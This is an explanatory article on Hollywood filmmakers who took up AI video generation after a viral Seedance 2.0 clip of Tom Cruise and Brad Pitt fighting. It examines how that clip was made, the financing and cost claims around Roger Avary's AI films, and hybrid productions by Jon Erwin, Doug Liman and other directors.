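# Hollywood filmmakers who embraced AI video after the Seedance 2.0 Cruise–Pitt clip

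## The Cruise–Pitt clip and how it was made

AI video generators turn written prompts into video. By early 2026 the best of them also produced dialogue, sound effects and music. Many people in the American film industry see these tools as a threat to their work, but others have adopted them. Some directors and producers hope to finance features as AI projects or to add generated scenes to live-action films, and some expect one person, or even a member of the audience, to make a whole film. In February 2026 a 15-second clip brought the dispute to a much wider public.

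The clip appears to show Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt in a fistfight on a crumbling rooftop at twilight, though neither man took part. The New York Times, in *Why an A.I. Video of Tom Cruise Battling Brad Pitt Spooked Hollywood* (2026), noted that it had the sweeping camera angles, stunt choreography, crisp sound effects and haunting music of an expensive production. Ruairí Robinson, a Dublin-born director of science fiction films and commercials, posted the clip. He had received an Oscar nomination for a short film in 2002, according to Ruimy (2026) on the film site World of Reel. He used Seedance 2.0, a video generator from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

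Kotaku (2026) dates Robinson's post on X to 10 February 2026, though the copy embedded in its article is dated 11 February, probably because of time zones. Robinson wrote, "This was a 2 line prompt in seedance 2," and joked about the people who kept announcing that Hollywood was "cooked" (finished). The clip had 1.3 million views on X within 48 hours, according to International Business Times UK's *Hollywood Panics After AI Makes Tom Cruise Fight Brad Pitt* (2026), and more than 5 million by 16 February, according to Inside Edition's *Uproar Over AI-Generated Brad Pitt And Tom Cruise Fight Scene* (2026). The Week's *Pitt vs. Cruise* traces the clip's surge to a repost by Rhett Reese, a writer of the *Deadpool* films.

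Robinson posted other videos in the same few days, including one of the two stars fighting a robot and one of Pitt facing a sword-wielding "zombie ninja". Some descriptions confuse the original clip with these. The Times, in *Why an Irish film-maker's AI Epstein video has Hollywood terrified* (2026), quotes dialogue in which Pitt accuses Cruise of murdering the financier Jeffrey Epstein. But that dialogue probably comes from a separate video, which Robinson posted on 11 February with the caption "Jeffrey Epstein knew too much" and which the Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2026) reproduces.

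In the Times interview a month later, Robinson again said that he had made the video in minutes from a two-line prompt. He called it "a dumb joke" and said his first reaction to it was "Oh shit." He also asked why a Marvel production should spend seven months simulating water or a tidal wave when a prompt can produce something comparable in minutes. His argument about visual effects (VFX), the images that artists create or change after filming, depends on how much of the rooftop fight came from the prompt.

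### What Seedance 2.0 does

Seedance 2.0 users can type a prompt alone or attach images, videos or sounds as references to fix a face, a movement, a place or a voice. ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) sets the maximum at nine images, three video clips and three audio clips per request. In the prompt, the user specifies what each file is for. In one of ByteDance's examples, the first image is a storyboard of the shots and camera movements, the second shows the character, the third the setting and the fourth the props, and the prompt is for a 15-second short film that combines them.

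Seedance 2.0 generates video and stereo sound together, with music, background noise and voices timed to the action and lip movements. Previously, people often generated silent video and added sound afterwards. The model also makes several shots and the cuts between them in a single pass. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, this makes a character or a room more likely to look the same from one shot to the next than if the user generated each shot separately and joined them later.

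Each run of the tool produces a clip of 4 to 15 seconds. ByteDance's technical report, *Seedance 2.0* (ByteDance Seed, 2026), gives the native resolution as 480p or 720p, below the 1080p of ordinary high-definition television. TechNode (2026) reported a much higher resolution, 2K, for the test version. For a longer scene, the user can ask the model to extend an existing clip forwards or backwards in time. The user can also edit a clip, for instance by replacing a character or changing an action while keeping the rest as it was.

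ByteDance has published little about how Seedance 2.0 works. The Batch lists the model's architecture, size and training data as undisclosed, except that ByteDance calls the architecture "sparse", which usually means that only part of the network processes any given input.

In ByteDance's own tests of clips made from text alone, Seedance 2.0 scored 3.75 out of 5 for motion, against 3.10 for the runner-up, the Chinese generator Kling 3.0. Nearly 98 per cent of its clips scored at least 3, but only about one in ten scored 5. The model also ranked first for text-to-video in April 2026 on Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous clips and vote for the better one. It had 1,450 points, 79 more than Google's Veo 3.1. So the tool was the best or close to it, but its typical output was usable, not superb. A filmmaker who wanted something as polished as the rooftop fight would probably have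 to run it several times and keep the best result. Neither Robinson's post nor the Times interview gives the number of attempts.

Attempts are cheap by film standards. One reseller charges $0.30 per second of 720p video, according to The Batch, so a 15-second generation costs $4.50. Producing finished video still takes much more work than typing a two-line prompt. A professional creator named Tang told Sixth Tone, for *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*, that a minute of finished video now took her roughly half a day, down from three or four days.

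ByteDance's launch page describes the model as "still far from perfect" and lists unstable detail, occasional audio distortion, inconsistency when there are several characters, badly rendered text and weak results on complex edits. The technical report also lists small deformations of bodies and objects, implausible motion in unusual cases, visual noise, and incorrect lip movements when several people speak. Most of these flaws would matter more in a feature film than in a brief fight between two characters.

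### When it came out, and who could use it

ByteDance's launch page and Sixth Tone both date the official release of Seedance 2.0 to 12 February 2026. Sixth Tone also reports that a preliminary version entered open testing on 7 February on Jimeng, ByteDance's AI video platform in China. This accounts for the other published dates: Asia Society's *China 5* gives 7 February as the release date, while TechNode described the model as still in internal testing on 10 February. "Open" may overstate the access, since PetaPixel's *A New AI Video Model From ByteDance is Making Waves* (2026) reported on 9 February that only select Jimeng users had the tool.

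Robinson therefore posted his clip during the test, a day or two before the launch. At the time, ByteDance officially offered the model only in China, and how he got access is unclear.

On Monday 9 February, Jimeng's operators barred users from supplying realistic photos or videos of people as references. They acted after Pan Tianhong, the founder of a Chinese technology media outlet, uploaded a picture of his face and the model generated a voice nearly identical to his, although he had given it no recording. If Robinson made the clip on Jimeng after the ban, he should not have been able to upload pictures of Cruise and Pitt, or footage of human stunt performers. He may have made it earlier, or on a version without the block. Pan's experience also suggests that the model had learnt what some public figures look and sound like, so the actors' names in a prompt might have been enough.

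Over the following months, ByteDance added the model to CapCut, its video-editing app, for paying users in the United States, Japan, parts of Europe and several other regions. The CapCut version had a filter to block input images containing real faces or copyrighted characters. By July 2026, Adobe's *Generate videos with Seedance* (2026) explained how to use the model in Firefly, Adobe's AI service, and ByteDance already had a successor, Seedance 2.5.

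### Aron Peterson's challenge

"AI-generated" can describe two different methods. In text-to-video, the user supplies only a written prompt, and the model generates the movements, camera angles, lighting and rhythm of the cuts. In video-to-video, the user supplies existing footage and the model transforms it, for example by replacing the performers' faces and the background. In that case, people have already done much of the creative and physical work, including designing the fight, performing it and choosing where to put the camera.

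The second method works well with footage shot against a green screen, a plain backdrop that editors can replace. ByteDance promotes this use for the newer model. *Seedance 2.5 green screen reference AI video generator*, a page for Dreamina, the company's Western video platform, says that "the reference handles the performance" while the prompt guides the environment, camera mood and style.

Aron Peterson, a writer and software developer who has worked in film production and visual effects, argued on the website of his Shokunin Studio that the rooftop fight was video-to-video. He first suspected this because the clip lacked the usual errors of AI video, which other Seedance clips had. The camera also moved like a handheld camera, which in his experience AI generators imitate badly. The A.V. Club's *Hollywood uncooked* reports another point from his post, that none of the punches landed. Stunt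 performers miss on purpose to avoid hurting each other, and Peterson saw no reason for a generated fighter to do the same.

Peterson wrote that he then went to Seedance's website and in ten seconds found green-screen footage of two stuntmen performing the same choreography. Seedance had used it for a different demonstration, a fight in the style of Japanese animation. Peterson posted a video that lined up the two fights. He inferred that a crew had filmed the stuntmen from several angles, and that someone had generated a clip for each angle, using the actors' faces as references, and joined the clips "for marketing".

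The matching choreography is by far the strongest evidence in this case. Two fights of any complexity are unlikely to match blow for blow by accident, so if these do match, human performers probably worked out the movements before any model generated Cruise or Pitt. Robinson's statement could still be literally true, because a request with two lines of text, a green-screen video and two photographs does contain a two-line prompt. But most readers took him to mean that he supplied only the two lines, and Peterson's evidence makes that doubtful.

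His other clues are weaker. Stunt performers pull their punches in film fights, and a model trained on films could easily reproduce the habit. The point about handheld cameras rests on what earlier generators could do, but in ByteDance's tests Seedance's motion score for special camera shots rose from 2.08 for version 1.5 to 3.92 for version 2.0. The angles didn't have to be generated separately either, because Seedance 2.0 can make several shots with cuts in one run and accepts up to three reference videos. The fight lasts 15 seconds, the longest clip it can produce in a single run. One run from green-screen references would explain the matching choreography just as well as Peterson's assembly of separate pieces.

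It is harder to judge whether the prompt was really only two lines long. ByteDance's own text-to-video example of a duel, between two swordsmen in a bamboo forest, uses a prompt of more than a hundred words that specifies the camera movements, the change to slow motion and the moment of the final cut. But ByteDance also says that the model can plan shots by itself, and its testers score how well the model turns a vague or short prompt into a coherent scene. Two lines might produce a good fight, but they would be very unlikely to reproduce one that two stuntmen had already performed, unless the model had been given that footage in some other way, for instance in its training data.

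No one has independently verified the match in full. The A.V. Club could not find the green-screen footage on Seedance's site. It thought the reference videos might be behind a paywall, and the links to further examples led to error pages. It still sided with Peterson because of his side-by-side video, and Pajiba, an entertainment site, went further, accusing Seedance of faking its results. Kotaku more cautiously concluded that the clip was "probably" face replacement and a new background laid over existing footage. *Viral AI Fight Between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt Sparks Alarm*, an early article in the filmmaking magazine No Film School, had argued the opposite, that the clip was not a traditional deepfake with faces pasted onto stuntmen.

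Even a perfect match in choreography would not show who supplied the footage or why. It therefore could not establish that ByteDance was involved in the clip, which Peterson's word "marketing" implies. Robinson may have found the footage on the site, as Peterson did, and tried it out.

Peterson asked Robinson and ByteDance directly whether the input was only two lines of text or also included green-screen video and face references. Neither is known to have answered publicly. During the first backlash, Robinson objected to the idea that he should "be killed for typing 2 lines and pressing a button", and in the Times interview he repeated the two-line account without mentioning the stuntmen. ByteDance's press statement addressed copyright and the unauthorised use of people's likenesses, and promised stronger safeguards. A copy of the full request, including any attached files, would show which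 inputs were used.

The difference is large for a producer. If the tool generated the fight from two lines of text, it replaced the stunt performers, the camera crew and the location. If it worked from green-screen footage, it replaced the set, the lighting and much of the visual effects work, but someone still had to hire two people who could fight.

Most people in Hollywood reacted to the clip before Peterson published his doubts, mainly with fear, indifference or interest. Reese was afraid. In a post that KinoCheck's *Tom Cruise Fights Brad Pitt* reproduces, he predicted that Hollywood was about to be "revolutionized/decimated", while studios sent ByteDance legal demands. Neil Jordan, who directed Cruise and Pitt in *Interview with the Vampire* (1994), was indifferent. He brought up the video when The Irish Times (2026) asked him about AI, but did not find the subject "that interesting,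 really". Roger Avary, co-writer of *Pulp Fiction*, was interested, and said around the same time that presenting his company as an AI business had put three features into production.

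## Roger Avary's plan to finance features as AI films

Avary described his plan to the podcaster Joe Rogan in an interview dated 11 February 2026. His remarks on AI began just after the three-hour mark and lasted less than three minutes, according to the time stamps in a summary of The Joe Rogan Experience's *#2452* (2026). He told Rogan that getting a film made was "almost impossible", that he had built a technology company "over the last year, basically making AI movies", and that investors had then backed three features.

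By his own account, Avary had been building the company for a year before the interview, and Seedance 2.0 had entered open testing only four days before the date of the episode, so Ruairí Robinson's Cruise–Pitt clip did not cause his decision. The interview and the clip came out within about a day of each other, and several reports mentioned them together.

### Why he could not raise money before

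Avary shared an Oscar with Quentin Tarantino for writing *Pulp Fiction*, but he has directed few films. Ruimy (2026), in *Roger Avary Says He Couldn’t Get a Movie Made*, counts four since 1993, including *The Rules of Attraction* (2002), and two more as a writer, *Silent Hill* and *Beowulf*. His last credit was *Lucky Day* (2019), a low-budget crime film.

Independent filmmakers usually have to raise money from several sources before they can shoot, often by selling distribution rights country by country. Avary told Rogan that he had tried this by travelling to Europe and meeting with companies such as A24, an American independent studio, with almost no success, according to Rude Vulture's *Roger Avery Claims AI Tech Instantly Unlocked Funding For Three New Movies*.

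Some of his difficulty may have been personal. Soap Central's *Pulp Fiction co-writer Roger Avary embraces AI filmmaking with three films* attributes his ten-year absence from the industry before *Lucky Day* to his 2009 manslaughter conviction. Avary does not make that link in the published extracts from the interview. If investors were wary of him in particular, his experience is a poor guide to what other directors face. But the complaint is common. JoBlo's *Roger Avary Is the Latest to Go All-In on AI*, though otherwise doubtful about the plan, agrees that mid-budget films are very hard to finance and that established filmmakers are struggling too.

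Avary is an unexpected advocate of AI, because he and Tarantino host a podcast about old films on which they praise VHS tapes, LaserDiscs and film prints. Earlier in the Rogan episode, according to the summary, the conversation turned to what cinema lost when it went digital. Film stock was expensive, so directors prepared carefully before shooting, while digital cameras let them keep rolling, which perhaps made performances less spontaneous. An AI generator makes another attempt even cheaper. Avary apparently did not discuss how this criticism of digital filmmaking fits with his support for AI.

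### The case for his approach

The best argument for Avary's plan is that investors risk less money on a cheaper film. An investor who puts $20 million into a film by a director without a recent hit can lose all of it, so most investors refuse or ask for a safer film. If the same film costs $2 million, more of them can afford the loss. Albert Cheng, who leads the team developing AI tools at Amazon MGM Studios, made a similar point that month. Parkel's article for The Independent, *Pulp Fiction co-writer says it was ‘impossible’ to sell his movies*, quotes him as saying that high costs make it hard to produce more and to "take great risk".

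Stephan Bugaj, a former Pixar employee, made the same argument from the director's side. He is chief creative officer of Genvid, which sells software for AI filmmaking. In Genvid's *Emmy Award-Winning, Pixar Veteran Commercially Releases “The Seeker,” An AI Generated Film*, he said that huge budgets force filmmakers to make "over-broad blockbusters" to earn the money back, and that cheaper production would let them tell other stories.

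The second advantage for Avary is a new group of investors. People who want to put money into AI may back a film company they would otherwise have ignored, and a director who can reach them does not need a studio's approval. Avary answered filmmakers who oppose AI by telling Rogan, "But all it is, is visual effects." On this view, a director who uses AI still writes the script, chooses the actors and decides what the film should be, and merely produces some of the images more cheaply.

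That answer is reasonable for a generated battlefield behind a real actor. It is much weaker if the actor is generated too, and Avary has not said publicly which he intends. The answer is also somewhat at odds with his pitch to investors. He said they invested because his was a technology company, but a film with cheaper effects still carries the usual risk of not finding an audience.

### The companies and the three films

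Rude Vulture reports that Avary's company, General Cinema Dynamics, is based in Texas and has a "proprietary stack of technology", but it is unclear what the stack contains. In a post on X that Soap Central reproduces, Avary announced that the company was "working closely" with Massive Studios, also known as Massive AI Studios, to bring feature-length AI productions to cinemas.

Massive Studios calls itself "AI-native", meaning it built its workflow around AI tools from the start. It makes films, television, animation and material for brands. *Creating the Impossible with AI* (2025), a promotional profile by Topaz Labs, which sells video-enhancement software, names the founders as Reza Sixo Safai, Alex Patrascu and Mike Ewing and reports that their projects have involved millions of prompts. Safai said in Genvid's announcement that AI "still needs human hands on the wheel".

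The same announcement describes Massive as a partner that would use a customised version of Genvid's production software, which is meant to take a studio from script to final edit. Artists first generate images of the locations and props, which they can reuse to keep the film's look consistent. They then make key frames, the still images that fix how a shot should look at particular moments, and use a video generator such as Kling or Runway to produce the movement between them. Dialogue and editing follow. Supervisors approve shots and track spending on all the generators from one screen. It is unclear whether Avary's films go through this system, but a feature with many generated shots would need something like it, because the generators make only short clips and someone has to keep hundreds of them consistent.

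Avary announced a family Christmas film for cinemas in the 2026 holiday season, a "faith-based movie" for Easter 2027 and a "big romantic war epic" without a date. Just before he brought up AI, he had been praising *The Chosen*, a crowdfunded series about the life of Jesus that is free to watch on its own app. According to the episode summary, he at first dismissed the series because it looked cheap, but had changed his mind by its third episode. He may have concluded that viewers of religious films will forgive a small budget, although he is not quoted as saying so.

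The war epic has the most to gain from AI because battles, period cities and crowds are the most expensive things to film conventionally.

Avary and Massive have said little publicly about how the films would be made. Avary said that they would play in cinemas, and JoBlo reports a statement from Massive's X account that they would blend traditional filmmaking with AI, which suggests that real actors would appear alongside generated shots or settings. Other evidence suggests heavier use of AI. Avary called the films "AI productions", and The A.V. Club's *Pulp Fiction's Roger Avary said "AI" and got funding for three movies* says that the footage on Massive's website "clearly looks AI generated", though that footage may not have come from Avary's films.

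JoBlo asked whether the films would have actors, and whether AI would produce whole sequences or only polish the script. Neither company is known to have answered. The February coverage did not include titles, cast, budgets, distributors or investors.

It is unclear what "in production" meant for Avary's films. On a conventional film, production is the shooting period, when the actors and crew are at work and most of the money is already committed. A company that generates its footage with AI can start with one artist and a software subscription. In February, Avary may have had three films well under way, or three scripts and some test shots.

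### What $5,000 a minute would buy

Avary told Rogan that visual effects that "used to be a million dollars a minute" now cost $5,000 a minute. Parkel and Soap Central both quote the claim, and Soap Central's longer version shows that he based it partly on his experience with *Beowulf*, a 2007 computer-animated film that used its actors' recorded movements to animate digital characters.

If he is right, the price has fallen by a factor of 200. Twenty minutes of effects would cost $100,000 instead of $20 million, and a 90-minute film made entirely this way would cost $450,000 instead of $90 million. PetaPixel's *This Studio is Planning to Produce 30 AI-Generated Movies in Four Years* (2025) reports that another AI studio, Staircase Studios AI, founded by the *Divergent* producer Pouya Shahbazian, had already claimed that it could make films of nearly studio quality for less than $500,000 each.

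The lower figure is plausible for some kinds of shot. One reseller charges $0.30 a second for Seedance 2.0, so a minute of raw video costs $18. A filmmaker with $5,000 could generate more than 270 minutes of video and keep only the best minute, or generate much less and pay several people to choose, correct and edit it, which would probably take most of the money.

The older figure is harder to accept as a general comparison. *Beowulf* was an unusually ambitious production that came out almost twenty years before the interview. Conventional effects in 2026 also vary widely in price, and removing a wire costs far less per minute than building a digital city. A producer deciding whether to use AI needs to know what a conventional effects company would charge now for the same shots, but Avary offered no example of one sequence priced both ways. He also judged the quality himself, saying that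 the $5,000 version was done "really, really well", and the films that might support this were not available to see.

The saving also applies only to the effects. Suppose everything else in a film, including the script, cast, crew, music and editing, costs $8 million. With 20 minutes of effects at the old price, AI would cut the total from $28 million to $8.1 million, or about 70 per cent. With only two minutes of effects, it would cut the total from $10 million to just over $8 million, or about 20 per cent. The saving might therefore determine whether a war epic gets made. A Christmas film set in a family's living room would cost nearly the same as before, unless the producers also used AI to replace the actors and sets.

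Such figures can leave out costs. Genvid said Bugaj's film *The Seeker*, for which AI generated all the visuals and music, used "less than $2,000 worth of AI usage credits", which users pay for to run the generators. That amount excludes the cost of developing Genvid's software and the time of Bugaj, who made the film almost entirely by himself. Genvid also put the cost at about 1/500th of equivalent animation made by its usual methods. That is an even larger saving than Avary's, but Genvid made the claim in the same announcement that launched the software for sale.

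Avary did not say whether his $5,000 covers wages, rejected attempts, corrections to shots that are almost right, or the development of his company's own technology. Releasing a film in cinemas also involves costs that AI generation does not reduce. For a wide release, the distributor's advertising alone can cost many times the $450,000 that a fully generated feature would require on Avary's figures, and cinemas keep a large share of the ticket money.

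### Whether investors were backing films or a fashion

The A.V. Club asked how much AI the films would really contain, and whether Avary had simply recognised "AI" as a useful marketing term. It noted that venture capital funds put more than $200 billion into AI in 2025.

Avary's own words are the best evidence that the AI label attracted investors. He told Rogan that the money came "just by attaching the word 'AI'" and because the company was "technology-based". He did not say that investors had compared two budgets and chosen the cheaper one. If he had won them over with a better method, he would probably have talked about it.

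Other AI studios also attracted prominent backers. McKay reports in *Meet Promise* that Promise, a Los Angeles studio that plans to combine traditional filmmaking with generative AI, launched with money from the media executive Peter Chernin and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Another, Staircase, had Huffington Post co-founder Kenneth Lerer as a partner and the producer Lorenzo di Bonaventura as an adviser. Shahbazian had sold 150 projects to the studios over 15 years, so he had other ways to get films made.

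These backers may have had better reasons than fashion for investing in a studio. Someone who finances a single film gets a share of that film's earnings, which is often nothing, while a part-owner of a studio also gets a share of its later films and of any technology it can reuse or sell. Genvid's chief executive, Jacob Navok, compared the new AI studios to the computer-graphics companies of the late 1980s and early 1990s, and likened Massive's Patrascu to John Lasseter, who directed Pixar's *Toy Story*. An investor who finds that comparison even slightly plausible could sensibly invest in Avary's company while expecting his Christmas film to lose money.

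It is hard to judge what the investors' backing shows without knowing how much money they put in. At Avary's figure of $5,000 a minute, three fully generated 90-minute films would cost $1.35 million in total, less than many independent directors need for one. An investment of that size would be a small risk and little evidence that the films are any good. Tens of millions would be stronger evidence, but would also mean that the films cost far more than Avary's figure implies.

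The interview mostly supports the objection. Avary showed that the AI label could help a director get funding after conventional financiers had turned him away, but not that AI is a better way to make films. A director with an unmade script may not care about the difference, since the money pays for the film either way. But such funding is a fragile basis for a career, because investors who came for the word "AI" may leave when it loses its appeal. Avary would then need finished films that had cost little and found an audience. No Film School's *‘Pulp Fiction’ Co-Writer Roger Avary Announces He’s Using AI* expressed hope that he might open up filmmaking to projects that would otherwise have had no chance, but also questioned whether such announcements would lead to anything beyond headlines.

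### The films in December 2026

The Christmas film is the first test of the plan, because Avary said it would be in cinemas "this holiday season". A few news searches in early December 2026 found no title, trailer, distributor or release date for it, and no report since February on any of the three films. The searches could have missed a small release, but a family film that needs to sell tickets before 25 December should have had posters and a trailer by then.

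Coverage of a different film indirectly suggests that Avary's Christmas film had not already opened widely as a fully generated feature. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* opened in Los Angeles on 4 December, and CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) treated it as the first of its kind. The Hollywood Reporter called it the first major fully AI-generated feature in US cinemas as far as anyone could tell, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). Neither outlet is likely to have missed an earlier wide release of a fully generated film. But a hybrid film with real actors could have opened already without contradicting either report.

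Ten months after the interview, there was no public sign of the film that was due first. It may have been delayed to another year, retitled, moved to a streaming service or stalled. All of this happens to conventional films too, so a missed date would not by itself mean that the AI had failed, but the promise of speed was part of the appeal.

The other two films were not yet late. The faith-based film was due at Easter 2027, which falls on 28 March and was still almost four months away, and Avary had never given a date for the war epic.

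## Directors who add AI to live-action films

By December 2026, other directors had released work that combines AI-generated images with real actors. The best documented is Jon Erwin, who became known for faith-based films such as *Jesus Revolution*. He created *House of David*, a biblical series for Amazon, and directed *Young Washington*, a historical drama that opened in US cinemas on 3 July 2026.

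Erwin thinks AI belongs in productions that keep their writers, actors and crew. His advice, in a Variety interview that Hiru News republished, is to "do everything you can for real" and only then use AI to enlarge the picture. In TheWrap's *‘House of David’ Showrunner Defends Using 5x More AI in Season 2*, he compares a filmed actor to "the hand inside a puppet", because the actor's movements drive the generated world around them.

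This division of work suits the tools. In an interview on the website of Runway, which makes one of the generators he used, Erwin said AI simulated water, rain, smoke and wind far better than any other effects software he had tried. These effects are also among the slowest and most expensive to create conventionally. Faces are harder because viewers notice tiny errors in an expression. When the screenwriter Paul Schrader called for an "AI protagonist" at an industry conference, Erwin disagreed and said working with actors was his "line in the sand", according to TheWrap's *Hollywood’s AI Appetite Has Sped Up*.

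### How Erwin made *House of David*

Erwin's production designer introduced him to AI image tools. On *House of David*, he first used them for previsualisation, the rough pictures that show a crew how a planned scene should look. Some were so good that he decided to increase their resolution and use them in the series.

The main AI-generated sequence in the first season tells the origin story of the giant Goliath, with a dark sky, rain, mountains and winged angels. The crew filmed actors against green screens and used AI to generate the mythical world, according to the Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs*. Erwin combined image generators, video generators and "up-res" tools, which raise a finished picture's resolution. His technology partner, Vu Technologies (2025), said Runway's Gen-3 Alpha model turned still images into video for the second season.

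Erwin told Runway that the hard part was making the separately generated shots match. The crew used conventional effects software alongside the generators to finish the sequence. Erwin said the work took a couple of weeks in total, and that the usual process would have taken four or five months.

Erwin said that 73 of the first season's 850 effects shots, or about 9 per cent, were AI shots, according to the Allard School of Law's *Amazon Prime Video uses AI to bring epic scenes to life*. The second season had between 350 and 400 AI shots, including battle scenes and crowds of thousands. By the end of that season, the crew was relying on 10 to 15 core tools.

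The published costs are low but hard to check. Jeff Thomas, who directed two episodes of the second season, told the Miami Herald that each episode cost less than $5 million, while studios had assumed the show needed $12 million to $15 million. Erwin would not disclose the budgets, but he said in an interview quoted by Chattaway that the whole first season cost less than one episode of some larger streaming shows.

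AI probably does not account for most of that saving in the first season, because the crew made 777 of the 850 effects shots without it. The Goliath sequence may have been unusually expensive to make without AI, but the show must also have saved money in other ways. The higher figure is what studios expected a series on the scale of *Game of Thrones* to cost, not a quote for the same shots.

### Generating the set during the shoot

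Erwin changed the order of work for *The Old Stories: Moses*, a three-part prequel to *House of David* starring Ben Kingsley. He had the idea over Christmas 2025, wrote the script in January and made a four-minute trailer entirely with AI. Amazon approved the series the same month. Erwin then prepared it in three weeks and shot it in one, with a crew of 100 who never left Los Angeles.

The actors performed in front of large LED screens that displayed the scenery. *The Mandalorian* had popularised this method in 2019, but its artists spent months building each digital setting before the shoot. Erwin said his team could create such settings in three or four days instead of ten weeks, which let them generate settings during filming. Editors and AI artists on the studio floor received the footage within minutes and could show the cast nearly finished scenes.

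For the parting of the Red Sea, the team used two AI generators, Kling and Luma, to produce 18 versions of the water in less than an hour. They discarded the failures and projected a tidal wave onto the screens so that Kingsley could react to it. For the Egyptian palace, the crew built columns out of cardboard boxes and used AI to cover them with carvings. The set had room for only 20 extras, so the crew used AI to add hundreds more.

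This is an advantage over an ordinary green-screen shoot, where an actor has to imagine the wave and the director may discover months later that the actor looked the wrong way. It also means the director has to choose the scenery much earlier.

Erwin has a commercial interest in the method. In April 2026 he launched Innovative Dreams, which sells it to other studios as "Realtime Hybrid Filmmaking". Broadcast (2026) reports that his production company, Wonder Project, founded Innovative Dreams with Luma, the maker of the video generator, and that Amazon's cloud business provides the computing. But the production dates support the claim that the method is fast, since *Moses* was shot in March and reached viewers in May.

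Erwin's rule about actors protects a leading actor's performance, but gives much less protection to an actor's appearance and none to the extras whom AI replaces. He kept AI away from Kingsley's performance, but used it to make Kingsley look younger as the young Moses. Roettgers (2026) reports in *AI video is moving beyond clip slop* that AI also produced the actors' costumes.

### What AI did in *Young Washington*

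*Young Washington* was a more conventional production. Erwin used AI to alter or generate about 100 shots, and employed five AI artists and an AI producer. In the scene he most often cites, George Washington and a companion nearly drown in an icy river. The crew built a 50-foot pool in Ireland and filmed the actors on a raft among artificial ice. The film uses that footage for the close-ups and AI-generated shots for the wider views of the river.

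The crew also rented real cannons and used AI to depict them firing. After the main shoot, Erwin found he was missing a scene with British soldiers, so he filmed two of his company's employees in street clothes and used AI to put them in uniform and on horseback. He made the crowds by copying the extras he had filmed with ordinary effects software, because he already had enough people on set and the older method worked.

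It is less certain whether Seedance was used in the film. DoNews' *Into the Crew, Onto the Set, Up on the Screen* (2026), a Chinese article that reads like promotion for ByteDance, claims that Erwin reopened the film two weeks before delivery and remade many of its effects with Seedance 2.0, and that one version of a water shot took about eight minutes. In the Variety interview, Erwin named Luma, Magnific and Amazon's Project Nara. Variety described these as platforms that bring together several AI tools, so he may have used Seedance through one of them.

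### What other directors leave to AI

Doug Liman, who directed *The Bourne Identity*, made much greater use of AI for settings in *Bitcoin*, a thriller about the search for the currency's inventor. TheWrap's *Inside Doug Liman’s $70 Million AI-Made Movie* describes a visit to the London set in March 2026. Liman shot the whole film in 20 days in a former car showroom lined with grey screens. The actors wore real costumes and walked on plain stairs and platforms, under flat overhead light instead of the usual film lighting. AI would supply about 200 locations, from Antarctica to Las Vegas, and the lighting on the actors.

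Production designer Oliver Scholl started designing those places in October with drawings and 3D models, which his team gave the AI as reference inputs. Cinematographer Henry Braham then lit each scene inside the AI program. Post-production lasted 30 weeks and involved 55 AI artists, so the method moved much of the work from the set to the computer.

*Bitcoin* is a hybrid film that uses real footage of the actors' performances, although its producers described it as the first "fully-generated" feature of studio quality. Accounts differ on how much of each performance will remain unchanged. Engadget's *Bitcoin biopic starring Casey Affleck to use AI to generate locations* reports that a casting notice reserved the producers' right to "change, add to, take from" what the actors did. Producer Ryan Kavanaugh later told TheWrap, "The performances are the performances." *Gal Gadot Defends Starring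 in AI Movie With Casey Affleck* (Loving, 2026) reports that Gadot, one of the stars, said she had insisted on keeping AI out of her own work.

But Ruimy (2026) cites a Deadline report that AI will make the faces of the actors playing Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Vladimir Putin look more like those of the real people. The promise may therefore cover the stars but not everyone in the cast.

Kavanaugh's figures for the saving have also changed. In the spring he said the $70 million film would have cost more than $300 million to make conventionally. By October he put the conventional cost at $200 million, according to Film Pro's *Hollywood Stops Being Afraid of AI*, a Russian summary of a Variety feature. He said that costs such as crew, equipment and locations had fallen from $130 million to $35 million. If so, everything else, including the fees of the stars and the director, fell from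 $70 million to $35 million. Generated scenery cannot directly explain that second drop, though a three-week shoot may have made the actors cheaper to hire. Kavanaugh called the conventional version "obviously unproducible", so no one would have spent the larger sum.

Michel Hazanavicius, the French director of *The Artist*, reportedly used AI for one major sequence in his new film, *The Third Hand*, which opens on a First World War battlefield. Vincent Maraval, who runs the sales and production company Goodfellas, said the scene took two days to shoot with AI and would have taken ten without it, according to AV Club's *The Artist director used AI in new film, says producer* (2026). Maraval called AI "the director's choice", but Hazanavicius was not at the event where Maraval spoke. Maraval also did not say what the AI produced, which could range from smoke to whole regiments.

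In *On This Day… 1776*, by contrast, AI generates all the images. Darren Aronofsky, the director of *Black Swan*, is an executive producer of this series of short films about the American Revolution. According to a press release quoted in PetaPixel's *Darren Aronofsky Debuts AI-Generated Series on the American Revolution* (2026), artists animated it with several AI tools, and members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA provided the voices. The series also employs editors, designers, directors and a team of writers led by Aronofsky's colleague Lucas Sussman, according to Ubirata Online's *Benjamin Franklin and The Battle of Brooklyn — in AI?*. Aronofsky's series keeps most of the people that Erwin wants to keep, but it gives up filmed performance, so the actors control only their characters' voices.

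Luc Besson plans to film actors and turn the footage into animation. His studio SEEN announced *The Furious Five* at a ByteDance event during the Cannes festival in May 2026, according to Yang's *AI Models Enter the Global Film Production Chain* (2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. SEEN's chief executive, Guillaume Lacroix, said that the crew could film the actors without green screens or a motion-capture stage. *Beowulf* had needed special equipment to record its actors' movements. Besson's method would be video-to-video, the process that Aron Peterson suspected was used to make the Cruise–Pitt clip. Besson is not known to have described how he will use it.

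The German director Tom Tykwer, who made *Run Lola Run*, is reportedly trying something similar with Seedance 2.5. DoNews describes *Volcano High* as a 10-to-12-minute film that appears to be a single unbroken shot. Tykwer's team filmed fewer than ten actors in a real school, then used the model to change the colours, clothes and rooms, add erupting volcanoes and fill the school with hundreds of students. In one test, the model turned three singers into about 20 people with different gestures and expressions.

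Tykwer apparently wanted real actors because the most moving moments are often accidents between people. That is a good reason to film a performance first, but the account needs his confirmation. ByteDance's cloud company is called Volcano Engine, so the title may also be part of the advertising.

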